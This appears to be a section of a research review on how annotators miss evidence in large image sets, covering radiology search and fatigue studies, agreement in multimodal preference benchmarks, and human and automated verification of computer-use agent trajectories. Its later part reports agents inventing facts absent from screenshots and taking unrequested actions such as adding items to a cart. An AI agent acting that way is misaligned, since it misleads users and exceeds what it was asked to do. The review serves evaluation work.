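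More time does not help with every kind of miss. Commenting on the 2021 experiment in *Visual Perception*, Wolfe (2021) recalls that people who had to spend longer on luggage X-rays did not get better at finding threats. Wolfe suggests that people overlooked the dots in the experiment but misread the threats in the luggage, which were ambiguous shapes. In the house example, more time should help an annotator who never looked at the ceiling in photo 31, but it may not help one who looked at the stain and took it for a shadow.

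### From one image to a hundred

Klein and Eckstein repeated the comparison with six trained students, who each searched 200 single images and 200 stacks of 100 slices. Half of the images and half of the stacks contained a target. The small target was a dot five pixels wide that appeared on five of a stack's 100 slices, while the large one was visible on nearly half of them. The students knew which target to look for before each trial and had no time limit.

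| Change from a single image to 100 slices | Small target | Large target |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 33 percentage points lower | No reliable change |
| Hits in which the person also marked the right place | 43 points lower | No reliable change |
| Misses in which the person never looked near the target | 36 points higher | 11 points higher |
| False-alarm rate | No reliable change | No reliable change |
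| Time spent before answering "absent" | 63 seconds longer | 25 seconds longer |
| Fixations (pauses of the gaze) before answering "absent" | 111 more | 26 more |

The increase in small targets that nobody looked at is large enough to account for the whole drop in the hit rate. The extra misses were search errors, in the terms Kundel and colleagues used for chest X-rays. In the set-size model, by contrast, misses rise even though the person inspects every image.

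Correctly located hits fell ten points more than hits overall, so in some stacks people rightly said a target was present but marked the wrong place. The set-size model also predicts this.

People took 63 seconds longer to search 99 additional slices for the small target, or about 0.6 seconds and one fixation per additional slice. For the large target, they spent a quarter of a second per additional slice and made about one fixation for every four slices. They had no deadline, so they chose this pace themselves.

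These conditions were more favourable than those of most annotation work, because targets were common and the students knew exactly what the targets looked like. But the students had to search the whole of each slice, since a dot could be anywhere in the noise, while a person looking for a ceiling stain can ignore the floor.

### When people decide to stop

Klein explains why people stopped so early using the useful field of view, the area around the point of gaze within which a person can reliably detect a given target. To measure it, Klein had the students stare at a cross while an image appeared for a quarter of a second. They then said whether there was a target at a marked spot one, four or seven degrees from the cross. Their accuracy fell much more steeply with distance for the small target than for the large one.

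Klein also measured what the students believed about their own vision. In one task, they moved the target away from the centre until they thought they could detect it with a stated accuracy, such as 70 per cent. They judged the two targets about equally visible in the periphery, but they were much worse at seeing the small one there.

For each student, Klein drew a circle around every fixation and calculated how much of the image or stack the circles covered. When the circles were based on what people could really see, they covered 44 percentage points more of the stacks in searches for the large target than for the small one. When they were based on what people believed they could see, coverage was about the same for both targets, with a ratio of 1.03 in stacks (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 1.44) and 0.95 in single images. People seemed to quit once they believed they had seen a certain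 share of the material, and for small targets they were wrong about how much they had seen.

Observers may have covered so much less of a stack than of a single image because they felt finished with a region after examining it on only some of the slices. When Klein treated all the fixations in a stack as if they had fallen on one slice, coverage was within about eight percentage points of coverage in the single-image search. Someone who has examined the upper right corner on slices 1 to 5, for example, may never look there on slices 6 to 20.

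The interval around 1.03 is wide enough to allow real differences between the targets, and six students are a small sample. The experiment recorded when people stopped but did not manipulate their beliefs about what they had seen, so it cannot prove that those beliefs made them stop. Klein acknowledges that people remember poorly where they have looked, although they may retain a rough idea of which regions they have covered.

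House photographs lack the continuity between images that makes a stack so misleading. The upper right corner of a kitchen photograph is unrelated to the same corner of a bathroom photograph, so an annotator who has checked one has no reason to skip the other. They may instead treat a photograph as checked because they opened it. Sets of nearly identical images, such as successive video frames, would be more like a stack.

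### How much of a scan radiologists look at

Radiologists do not have time to look directly at every part of a stack. Klein cites reading times of two to three minutes for breast tomosynthesis and typical fixations of 250 to 350 milliseconds. A radiologist could therefore make about 14 fixations per slice when reading 50 slices in three minutes with short fixations, but only about four when reading 90 slices in two minutes with long ones.

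Estimates of how much lung tissue radiologists cover when they read a CT scan vary widely; one is 69 per cent and another is 26.7 per cent. Different assumptions about the size of the useful field of view can produce a gap like this even when people move their eyes in the same way. If overlap between circular fields is ignored, a radius 1.6 times as long gives about 2.6 times the coverage, which is the ratio between the two estimates. Williams and Drew point out that the assumed size affects both estimates of coverage and the sorting of misses into search, recognition and decision errors.

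Radiologists find many nodules with peripheral vision, although a nodule just outside the circle is harder to detect. The lower estimate therefore doesn't mean that they see nothing in the other 73 per cent of the lung. Coverage can also be incomplete when radiologists read a single image. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites research in which radiologists inspected only about half of an image before deciding that it contained no lesion.

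Radiologists who look at less of each slice may even perform better. Klein describes a study by Trafton Drew and colleagues that divided radiologists into "scanners", who look around one slice before moving to the next, and "drillers", who keep their gaze on one spot while they scroll through many slices. The drillers were better at finding lung nodules, though they also tended to have more training and experience, which could explain some of their advantage. Klein suggests that a nodule that appears and disappears during scrolling may attract attention in peripheral vision. This would give little help to an annotator flicking through unrelated photographs, because everything changes from one photograph to the next.

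Teaching people to look at more of an image has had mixed results. Waite and colleagues report that students who learned to inspect a chest X-ray in a fixed order looked at more of it than untrained students but did not interpret it any better. In another study, physician assistants who learned specific eye movements became better at identifying nodules. Requiring annotators to open every photograph might likewise increase coverage more than it improves their labels.

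### More slices can also bring more evidence

More images can help people find things that are hard or impossible to see in fewer. In *Incorporation of CAD (computer-aided detection) with thin-slice lung CT* (Bhure, Cieciera and colleagues, 2023), three readers looked for lung nodules in scans of 100 cancer patients. They found an average of 121 nodules on slices five millimetres thick and 283 on slices one millimetre thick. The nodules averaged 4.1 millimetres across, so a single thick slice could blend a whole nodule with surrounding tissue.

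But finding more nodules did not clearly help the readers decide which patients had metastases (cancer that had spread to the lungs). Small harmless nodules are common. On the thin slices, the readers found nodules in an average of 60 patients, including about 30 of the 70 without metastases.

| Judging whether a patient had metastases | Thick slices | Thin slices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with metastases identified | 80% | 100% |
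| Share of patients without metastases cleared | 82% | 57% |
| Overall accuracy | 81% | 70% |
| Average reading time | 31 seconds | 60 seconds |

Bhure and colleagues found no significant difference in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well readers separate the two groups whatever criterion they use. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of slices, because the thin-slice scans also used more radiation and patients held their breath for them, both of which make images clearer. Readers also viewed the thin slices as projections that merge neighbouring layers. The reference standard was largely the consensus of the same three readers, aided by follow-up scans. These readers missed some nodules even on thin slices, where detection software found 49 more on average.

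In the house example, a close-up of the stained ceiling adds evidence about the stain, but a photograph of the garage only adds another place to search. Close-ups of every ceiling would add both evidence about the stain and more places to search, and would also show many harmless marks.

*Comparative observer effects in 2D and 3D localization tasks* separates the effect of extra evidence from that of search more cleanly. People located small targets more efficiently in stacks than in single images, where efficiency means performance relative to the best possible use of the information. The area to search was much smaller than in the study by Lago and colleagues, which had a seemingly opposite result, so people depended less on peripheral vision. Extra slices don't necessarily hurt performance when a person already knows roughly where to look. However, the lead author, Craig Abbey, told The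 Biomedical Scientist that observers treated the volume as "a stack of independent 2D images" and combined almost no information across slices. Annotators with three photographs of one stain may likewise judge each separately.

### Long shifts and heavy workloads

Annotators also work through many image sets in a day. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) summarises the largest study of workload in radiology, a retrospective analysis of 2,922,377 examinations by Hanna and colleagues. Major discrepancies, meaning serious disagreements about what the images showed, were more common with longer shifts and heavier workloads, and more of them occurred late in a shift. Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 images read by ten trainees on shifts of more than ten hours. The rate of major discrepancies rose from 1 per cent earlier in the shift to 2 per cent in the last two hours.

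Neither study assigned radiologists to shifts at random, so harder cases or different staffing could explain part of the pattern. Laboratory studies can give rested and tired readers comparable cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe four:

| Task | Readers | Rested | Tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone fractures, before and after a day's work | 40 | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| Lung nodules on CT, before and after a day's work | 22 trainees | 79% | 75% |
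| Major fractures on CT, after eight hours' work or rested | 20 in each group | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| Bone X-rays, by day and after a night shift | 12 | 0.926 | 0.806 |

The lung-nodule study also included 22 fully qualified radiologists, whose accuracy did not fall. Experience may protect against the decline, although the fracture study included qualified radiologists and still found one. The night shift had by far the largest effect, but it combines long work with lost sleep. Waite and colleagues note that radiologists in the night-shift study took longer over each case when tired and were slower to look at the fractures. An annotator with a fixed time per pair could not compensate by slowing down.

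The CO-OPS trial, a randomised trial led by Taylor-Phillips, found no decline in cancer detection over shorter periods. It used data from more than a million women in the English breast screening programme. Two readers examined each batch of about 35 mammograms. In half of the pairs both readers used the same order, and in the other half one reader went through the batch backwards. If attention fades, two readers who are tired at the same point should miss more cancers than two who are tired at different points. The cancer detection rates were almost identical, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95 per cent interval 0.97 to 1.06). Readers also recalled fewer women for further tests as a batch went on, which suggests that they raised fewer false alarms. The trial tested for fatigue only within single batches, so it provides little evidence about the tenth hour of a shift.

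*Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) also reports a null result, but a less informative one. The study compared 1,152 comments by radiographers, the staff who take X-rays, with radiologists' reports at an Australian hospital. Accuracy did not fall significantly as the average number of examinations per hour rose (p = 0.136), though it was always below 85 per cent in hours with more than seven examinations.

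The study hardly tested whether a heavier workload makes people less accurate, because the hospital put more staff on its busier shifts. Total workload rose by nearly half from each shift to the next, but the usual number of radiographers went from one to two to three, so each radiographer on the busiest shift had about a quarter less work than the one on the night shift. The study's accuracy measure could also be high when radiographers missed many abnormalities. Between six and seven in the evening, accuracy was 81 per cent, although the radiographers caught only 54 per cent of the abnormalities.

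### Number of images, time per image and total workload

An annotator who labels 30 pairs a day, with 40 photographs per pair, and spends three seconds on each photograph would need an hour to view all 1,200. With 200 photographs per pair, the same pace would take five hours. If the annotator still had only an hour, each photograph would get 0.6 seconds, about as long as Klein's students spent on each extra slice.

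The comparisons of single images with stacks cannot separate the effect of the number of images from the effect of time per image, because time per image could fall as the number of images rose. The instruction to search for longer separates these effects better, because it gave people more time with the same kind of stack. It removed most of the small-target misses, so too little looking probably explains more of the loss than the number of slices does. This conclusion applies to targets that people recognise once they look at them.

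The studies of shifts measured total workload, and most did not record how long radiologists spent on each image. A radiologist on a busy shift may read faster, be more tired or have harder cases, any of which could raise the error rate. Giving annotators fewer pairs per day might reduce fatigue, but unless they also get more time for each pair, they could still choose a label without looking at parts of some images.

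## Agreement among annotators in multimodal preference datasets

Picking the better of two finished answers may be easier than searching images and writing a report, as a radiologist does, because the answers suggest what to look for. Researchers have built several datasets of such choices for answers about images and videos, called multimodal because they combine text with other media. The correct labels are often unknown, so the researchers mostly report how often annotators agree.

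*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs of answers for testing reward models. Slightly more than half of the pairs took their labels from existing datasets with known answers, and experts hired at 250 dollars an hour labelled the rest. People compared answers to open-ended requests, such as describing a picture in detail, in only 1,277 pairs, about a quarter of the benchmark. For each of these pairs, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better, or whether the two were about equal, and the majority decided the label.

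For exam questions and maths problems, the experts saw only one answer, which had reached the right result, and checked its reasoning. The builders removed about 40 per cent of these questions because the reasoning was flawed. If most of the experts missed a flaw, the answer stayed in the benchmark as the correct one.

### What better instructions changed

Before the main round, Yasunaga and colleagues ran pilots and rewrote the instructions. Unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61 to 75 per cent, and comparisons without conflict rose from 63 to 75 per cent.

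These figures give a rough estimate of accuracy if each annotator is right with probability p on every answer, independently of the others. The probability that all three agree, because all are right or all are wrong, is then p³ + (1 − p)³. Unanimity of 61 per cent implies a p of 0.85, and 75 per cent implies 0.91. These estimates are optimistic because annotators who overlook the same detail are wrong together and still count as unanimous.

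The new instructions told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, which may also have raised agreement without helping anyone see more. In the pilots, some annotators had raised ambiguous points, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the image did not make this clear. Annotators who stop raising such points will agree more often. Leaving them out is sensible when the image cannot resolve the ambiguity, but a faint ceiling stain is also ambiguous until someone looks closely. The instruction about omissions should help in that case, since it gives annotators a reason to mark down a summary that never mentions the stain.

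### 68 or 98 per cent agreement on the same items

How dataset builders count agreement can matter more than the instructions they give annotators. For *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected about 3,000 items, each with one image and two explanations of whether the image is a real photograph or AI-generated. Annotators could choose either explanation, call a tie or say that both were bad. Two annotators labelled the same 100 items and agreed on 68 per cent of them. They agreed on 98.3 per cent of the items where both chose a winner.

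In a sample of 100 items, agreement of 98.3 per cent is possible only if the annotators disagreed on one item out of 58 to 60. The figure excludes the other 31 disagreements, in which at least one annotator saw no winner. Yang and colleagues suggest that the annotators had different standards, so that one called two weak explanations "both bad" while the other chose the better one. That would be fairly harmless, but an annotator who overlooks the deciding detail may also call a tie, and the 98.3 per cent would exclude that mistake too. The paper's abstract gives only this figure for human agreement, next to a score of 88.76 per cent for the best model.

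Narrow questions also produce high agreement. For *MMMG*, Yao, Hu and colleagues (2025) designed tasks with objective answers, such as whether a snowman lacks a carrot nose, and kept only a tenth of the machine-written instructions. Three annotators answered 2,596 questions about images, sound and text that models had generated, with average agreement of 97.1 per cent. Their answers are not preference labels, but the result fits the laboratory finding that people do better when they know exactly what to look for.

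### What happens to disputed pairs

Dataset builders often remove the pairs that annotators disagree about. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the three annotators gave three different verdicts, and those that the majority called equal. Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) removed more when they built Omni-RewardBench, the benchmark in *Omni-Reward*, which has 3,725 pairs of outputs across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students from the author team wrote criteria for comparing the outputs, then labelled each pair independently. The team dropped 23 per cent of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15 per cent because the students could not agree on a preference. If both percentages refer to the original set, as the stated total of 38 per cent implies, the students disagreed on about one in five of the samples with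 usable criteria.

Jin and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701. Alpha corrects for chance, as κ does, but works with any number of annotators. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the students' disagreement was about 30 per cent of the level expected by chance.

Removing a pair that annotators disagree on makes sense when the dispute is about taste, because there may be no correct label to recover. A dispute about what the images show is different because it can have a correct answer. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs of house summaries, the correct label is A because of a stain in one photograph. Three annotators work independently, and each chooses A if they find the stain and B if they miss it. If the dataset's builders keep only unanimous pairs, they discard the pairs where only one or two annotators found the stain,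 but keep any pair that all three labeled incorrectly because they missed it.

| Chance that each annotator finds the stain | All choose A (correct) | All choose B (wrong) | Disputed and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72.9 | 0.1 | 27.0 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.5 | 75.0 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 34.3 | 63.0 |

In the last row, 93 per cent of the remaining labels are wrong even though the annotators agree on all of them. In every pair that the builders removed, at least one annotator had found the stain, so a second look at the photograph could have recovered the correct label. Keeping the majority verdict instead of removing disputed pairs would not help much here, since the majority would be wrong 78 per cent of the time.

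These errors are hard to notice in a dataset of mostly easy pairs. Suppose the builders add 900 pairs that everybody labels correctly to the 100 pairs in the middle row. Filtering raises label accuracy from 95 per cent for an average annotator to 98.6 per cent. It also cuts the share of hard pairs from 10 to 2.7 per cent, but half of the remaining hard pairs have the wrong label. A reward model could score well on such a benchmark without judging hard pairs correctly.

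*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used ties instead of discarding them. More than 50 annotators scored answers for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, then ranked them and gave reasons. Eight experts periodically checked their work, and annotators redid low-quality samples. When several answers were equally poor, an annotator wrote a correct one. When several were equally good, an annotator wrote a version with a deliberate error. The annotator knows that the version with the added error is worse, but the better answer may still have faults that nobody noticed. For example, two summaries of a house that both leave out a stain look equally good to an annotator who has not seen it, and one of them could become the preferred answer.

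### One image or one video

Most of these labels judge answers about a single image. Every item from Yang and colleagues has one image, as do the examples printed in the Multimodal RewardBench paper and the 528 image-understanding pairs in Omni-RewardBench. The image questions in MM-RLHF also appear to concern one image each. Annotators spent more than eight minutes on average on those that needed long answers. If they spent eight minutes on a question about 40 photographs, they would have 12 seconds per photograph, including the time to read, score and rank the answers.

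Videos are closer to a large set of images. They account for 4,235 of the 29,997 questions in MM-RLHF and for 443 pairs in Omni-RewardBench. The Omni-RewardBench videos last 30 to 358 seconds and average 207, so the average video would give about 200 images at one frame per second. But Jin and colleagues calculated their alpha across the whole benchmark, which includes generated sound and 3D objects, so it can't show whether people agree less about longer videos.

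No published experiment appears to test how label accuracy changes with the number of images. The videos in Omni-RewardBench differ in length by a factor of twelve, so anyone with the students' individual votes could at least compare how often the students agreed on short and long videos. High agreement on the long videos would be hard to interpret, though, because the students might have missed the same moments.

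### Pairs made without annotators

Developers who train models on several images at once often create the preference pairs automatically. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) starts with single images that already have captions. It puts the images in a sequence and joins their captions in the same order to make the preferred answer. To make the rejected answer, it deletes or shortens some captions or swaps them between images. Nobody has to search the images to tell which answer is worse, because the program introduced the error. Other pairs contrast the description of a marked region with that of a different region.

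They train on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does not need a separate reward model. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The probability that the model gives to an answer is π, the probability from a frozen copy is π_ref, and β is a constant, here 0.1. This is the reward-model loss from earlier with β log(π / π_ref) as the score, so training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

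Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested how completely the model LLaVA-OV-7B described a sequence of images. Its coverage score was 74.0 per cent with four images and 10.3 per cent with eight. After their training, the scores rose to 100 and 83.3 per cent. These scores measure the model's answers, not human attention, but they show the kind of omission annotators have to catch. An annotator who skips the same images as the model will not notice that the answer omits them.

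In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) similarly train a reward model without human preference labels. They take captions from the web and change one fact in many of them, such as the colour of a fence. The reward model learns to score the original caption higher than the altered one. They used labelled data only to choose which layer of the underlying model to read. The largest version beat GPT-4o, a 2024 model, by 6.6 points on one benchmark and matched it on Multimodal RewardBench.

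Changing a single word keeps the length and style of the two captions nearly identical, so the reward model has to learn from the fact that differs. A reward model trained instead on human captions paired with model-written ones scored 36 per cent on Multimodal RewardBench, which is worse than guessing. Those captions differed in authorship, length and style as well as accuracy, and the model could learn from any of these differences. Style could also sway human annotators in the house example, since answer B reads better.

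The choice of edits also determines which errors the reward model learns to detect. Li, Fan and colleagues split the altered captions in half by whether another model could detect the change, then trained one version of the reward model on each half. The two versions had similar benchmark accuracy but differed by 6.4 points in judging hallucinations (claims that the image does not support). A reward model trained on wrong colours and numbers may therefore do little to penalise an answer that leaves out a stain. *Zooming from Context to Cue* comes closer to that error by deleting captions, but its program does not choose them based on what real models tend to overlook.

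### Radiologists choosing between two reports

Experts can disagree about which answer is better even when they have only one image to check. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023) had 16 radiologists compare two reports on the same chest X-ray, one written by a radiologist during normal hospital work and the other by the AI system Flamingo-CXR. The study covered 304 cases from the United States and 250 from India. Two radiologists judged each case from a single frontal image without knowing where the reports came from, and they could call the reports equivalent.

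Radiologists rated the AI report as equivalent or better in 43 per cent of the American cases and 60 per cent of the Indian ones. In each country, at least one of the two radiologists gave it that rating in more than 60 per cent of cases. If the 43 per cent is an average over all ratings, the two radiologists must have split on more than a third of the American cases, with only one preferring the human report. They agreed more often on easy material such as normal X-rays from India, where both rated the AI report at least as good in 77 per cent of cases.

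Missing images may explain some of the verdicts. The original reports were written with access to earlier scans and the patient's history, which the radiologists in the study did not have. In a separate task, radiologists corrected one report at a time, and the errors they marked included references to earlier measurements and to views they could not see. A true statement can therefore look invented to someone who has not seen the relevant image, such as an annotator who judges a claim about the ceiling stain without opening photo 31.

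Style may also affect preferences. Tanno and colleagues used the radiologists' corrections to revise the AI reports, then asked other radiologists to compare the revised and original versions. Some corrections replaced a sentence with a single word, such as "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), which made the report more accurate but less natural. The revised reports still lost some comparisons, perhaps partly for this reason.

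### Why comparing differs from screening

An annotator comparing two answers can start with the points on which they differ, whereas a radiologist screening an X-ray has to consider everything that might be wrong with it. In one item from Yang and colleagues, the first explanation notes that the airline's name on an aircraft reads "DOTTA", while the second calls the photograph genuine, so an annotator only has to read the lettering. The house summaries give a weaker cue because they show that water damage is in dispute but not which of the 40 photographs to check. Even so, looking for water damage is easier than looking for any defect, so miss rates from screening probably overstate how often annotators miss evidence on points where the answers differ.

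The error-correction task gives some idea of how often such a cue exists. Of the cases with a clinically significant error, 73 per cent of the American ones and 79 per cent of the Indian ones had errors of this kind in only one of the two reports. In the rest, both reports contained one, though not necessarily the same one. A radiologist comparing the reports would therefore often have had a difference to investigate.

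Two answers from the same model may provide fewer cues. Suppose each summary has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out the stain. If the omissions are independent, exactly one summary leaves it out in 42 per cent of pairs, and both do in 9 per cent. If the summaries always make the same omission, both leave it out in 30 per cent of pairs, and no pair differs on it. Real pairs will usually fall in between.

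An omission that both answers share doesn't make the preference label wrong, because it counts equally against each. It matters when annotators must also judge whether each answer is correct, as in Multimodal RewardBench, because that judgement requires screening. The preference label also doesn't train the model to mention the stain, since neither answer does. Such errors may be more common than 27 and 21 per cent, because those figures only include errors the radiologists noticed.

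## Annotators judging computer-use agents from long runs of screenshots

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen. It receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a few typed words, and receives the next screenshot. The full record of screenshots and actions is called a trajectory. An annotator reads the user's request, goes through the trajectory and decides whether the agent did what the user asked.

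The annotator gives each trajectory a success label instead of choosing between two trajectories. This is closer to screening an X-ray than to comparing two reports on it, so annotators may miss more mistakes than they would when comparing pairs. But developers also train agents on success labels, and a trajectory labelled a success forms a preference pair with one labelled a failure for the same request. If an annotator overlooks the one screenshot that shows a mistake, the failed trajectory can become the preferred one.

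### What counts as success

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, separate two questions that annotators can easily confuse. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process label records how well the agent worked, given the obstacles it met. If an agent finds the right product but reaches a login page it cannot pass, and reports this clearly, it succeeds on process but fails on outcome.

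Annotators can disagree about the outcome even when they have seen the same things. If a user names one restaurant-booking site and the agent books the table through another, Rosset and colleagues would normally accept this, because the user mainly wanted a table. They also forgive an agent that rounds $5.95 to $6, but not one that makes an unrequested purchase or invents a fact. Part of the disagreement in the studies below comes from differences over such rules, and examining the screenshots more closely would not remove it.

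### Judging alone, then with a verifier's reasons

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research and the company Browserbase released CUAVerifierBench, a set of trajectories with human labels for both questions. They built it to test verifiers, automatic systems that judge whether a trajectory fulfilled the task. One part also shows what happens when annotators get a verifier's help.

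This part has 106 trajectories by Fara-7B, a small web-browsing agent. External annotators practised on ten trajectories with known labels, then at least two annotators judged each of the 106. In the first stage, they saw the request, the trajectory and a list of criteria without scores. In the second, they saw the verdict, scores and reasoning of the Universal Verifier, a system the team had built, and said whether they agreed.

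Annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements, or 16.6 per cent. They changed 31 from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier, and three from failure to success, two in agreement with the verifier and one against it. They also changed 25 process judgements, 21 of them to match a failure that the verifier had identified.

One annotator described several cases of giving too much credit to work that looked right. In one, the user wanted the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent set the correct filters and sorted the cars by price, so the annotator trusted its choice. The verifier's reasoning identified a cheaper car still visible in the filtered results. In another, the agent listed the services available at some UPS collection points. The services sounded normal for UPS and the annotator accepted them, but later rechecked the screenshots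 and found that none showed those services.

The annotator has to catch the two mistakes in different ways. The cheaper Porsche was visible on the screen, as the stain was in photo 31. No screenshot showed the UPS services, so the annotator had to check everything the agent had seen to establish that it had made them up. The annotator admits to filling such gaps with knowledge that was "likely true".

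In a third case, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn but never gave it to the user. The annotator had not noticed the difference between finding the information and delivering it. Catching this error needed no visual search, so the 31 changes from success to failure are not a count of overlooked images.

### Corrections or deference

Nobody independently established which of the 106 trajectories had succeeded, so an annotator who switched to the verifier's verdict may have corrected a mistake or may have deferred to a system that was wrong, as people sometimes do with automated advice. Annotators in the second stage had to say whether they agreed with a stated verdict, which may have encouraged deference. The study also had no group that took a second look without the verifier's reasons, so it cannot show how many mistakes people would have found by themselves.

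The published error rates are detailed enough to reconstruct how the annotators' combined verdicts compared with the verifier's:

| Outcome verdicts on 106 trajectories | People judging alone | After the verifier's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| People and verifier both say success | 11 | 11 |
| People say success, verifier says failure | 18 | 6 |
| People say failure, verifier says success | 4 | 4 |
| People and verifier both say failure | 73 | 85 |

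The verifier was much stricter than the annotators, so 18 of the 22 initial conflicts were over trajectories that the annotators had accepted. Even annotators who deferred to the verifier without thinking would mostly have switched from success to failure. The direction of the changes is therefore weak evidence that annotators were correcting mistakes.

The details provide better evidence, and they suggest that at least some of the changes were probably corrections. Whether a cheaper Porsche appears in the listings is a factual question, and the annotator who went back to the UPS screenshots was checking the claim against the images. People also continued to accept six trajectories that the verifier rejected. The share of changes that were corrections matters a great deal, because if all were, annotators working alone had wrongly accepted about 12 of the 29 trajectories they passed, and if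 none were, the verifier made the labels worse.

A reviewer who judges the disputed trajectories without knowing either verdict could distinguish between the two explanations. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) similarly tests its own human labels by comparing each annotator's labels with those a reviewer gave before seeing the annotator's.

Agreement between the annotators is also inconclusive. Among the 103 trajectories with two usable sets of labels, they disagreed on 21 outcomes at first (22 elsewhere in the paper) and 18 afterwards. Raw agreement rose from 79.6 to 82.5 per cent, but κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

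κ fell because the labels became more lopsided. Annotators called about 39 per cent of the trajectories successes at first and about 25 per cent afterwards, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 0.53 to 0.63. Holley and Guilford's G, which is less affected by lopsided labels, rises from 0.59 to 0.65. Whichever coefficient is used, two people who have read the same argument may agree more often even if it is wrong.

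The same problem affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. After annotators had read the verifier's reasons, κ between the verifier and their combined labels was 0.63 in this experiment and averaged 0.58 over three runs of the verifier. κ between the verifier and the labels annotators gave on their own was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between two annotators, although raw agreement was almost equal, at 79% and 79.6%.

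### How the verifier searches the screenshots

Rosset and colleagues designed the Universal Verifier so that it would not miss a decisive screenshot in a long trajectory. It works in steps, each of which makes one or more calls to a language model that can read images.

1. The model writes a rubric, a list of separate criteria with points for each, from the user's request alone. In early versions the same call wrote and scored the rubric, and the model tended to choose criteria that suited what the agent had done.
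2. The model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. This gives a matrix with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. For a request to find the face wash that a men's magazine recommends and buy it on Amazon, screenshot 9 scores 10 for the recommendation and screenshot 13 scores 10 for the purchase.
3. For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k most relevant screenshots, for example five. If two have the same score, it prefers the later one, which is more likely to show the final state.
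4. The model examines each of these screenshots and records what it shows about the criterion.
5. The model rescores the rubric, which it had first scored from the agent's text and actions alone. Where a screenshot contradicts the agent, the screenshot counts. A large difference between the two scores may mean that the agent invented something.
6. The model checks the trajectory for side effects that the rubric did not anticipate. In one case the user wanted to compare delivery times for a coolant sensor and the agent also put the sensor in the shopping cart.

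The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. One user asked what it cost to reserve a window seat on a direct flight from Singapore to Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for finding that there were direct flights, and 1 of 4 for reporting the cost. Its score was 10/13, or 0.77, just below the 0.8 needed for success. If there had been no direct flights, the third criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9. The verifier decides the outcome separately.

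A model therefore looks at every screenshot at least once, then looks again at the ones relevant to each criterion. One trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. In the house example, this would mean checking whether each photograph could show water damage, then studying the most likely ones. The method can still fail if the deciding screenshot gets too low a relevance score, or if neither the rubric nor the search for side effects covers the mistake.

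### Fewer false successes, with favourable labels

Rosset and colleagues compared their system with two earlier verifiers. WebVoyager's evaluator receives the agent's final answer and all the screenshots together, or the last 30 if there are too many. WebJudge receives the list of actions and a few screenshots that a model rated as relevant. They tested the verifiers on the 106 trajectories above and another 140 that experts at Microsoft labelled.

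| Verifier and underlying model | Failures accepted, 140 set | Successes rejected, 140 set | Failures accepted, 106 set | Successes rejected, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

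Giving the older verifiers a newer model mostly made them stricter, so they accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. The Universal Verifier is strict too, but it distinguishes successes from failures better. If accepting a success counts as a hit and accepting a failure as a false alarm, its d′ on the 140 trajectories is about 2.8, compared with 1.4 for WebVoyager and 1.3 for WebJudge when all three use GPT-5.2. On the 106 trajectories, the figures are 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2.

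Both sets of labels favour the Universal Verifier. The team used the 140 trajectories while developing it, so it may fit the judgements of those particular experts. Annotators gave the reference labels for the 106 trajectories after reading the verifier's reasons. The labels they gave without those reasons would have made it look worse, since it rejected 62 per cent of the trajectories they had accepted. The comparison supports searching by criterion, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

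### Rechecking labels that people had already given

Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had produced a larger set of human judgements, *AgentRewardBench*, a year earlier. It contains 1,302 web-browsing trajectories from five benchmarks. An expert reviewed each one and recorded whether the agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself. Annotators agreed on success 89.3 per cent of the time, though this figure comes from only one combination of agent and benchmark.

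Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck a sample of 30 trajectories that the original annotators had called successes, and the expert rejected eight. In one of these, the user had asked for the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent had chosen a listing with a phone screenshot. The original annotator may have only glanced at the picture, or may have read the request more loosely.

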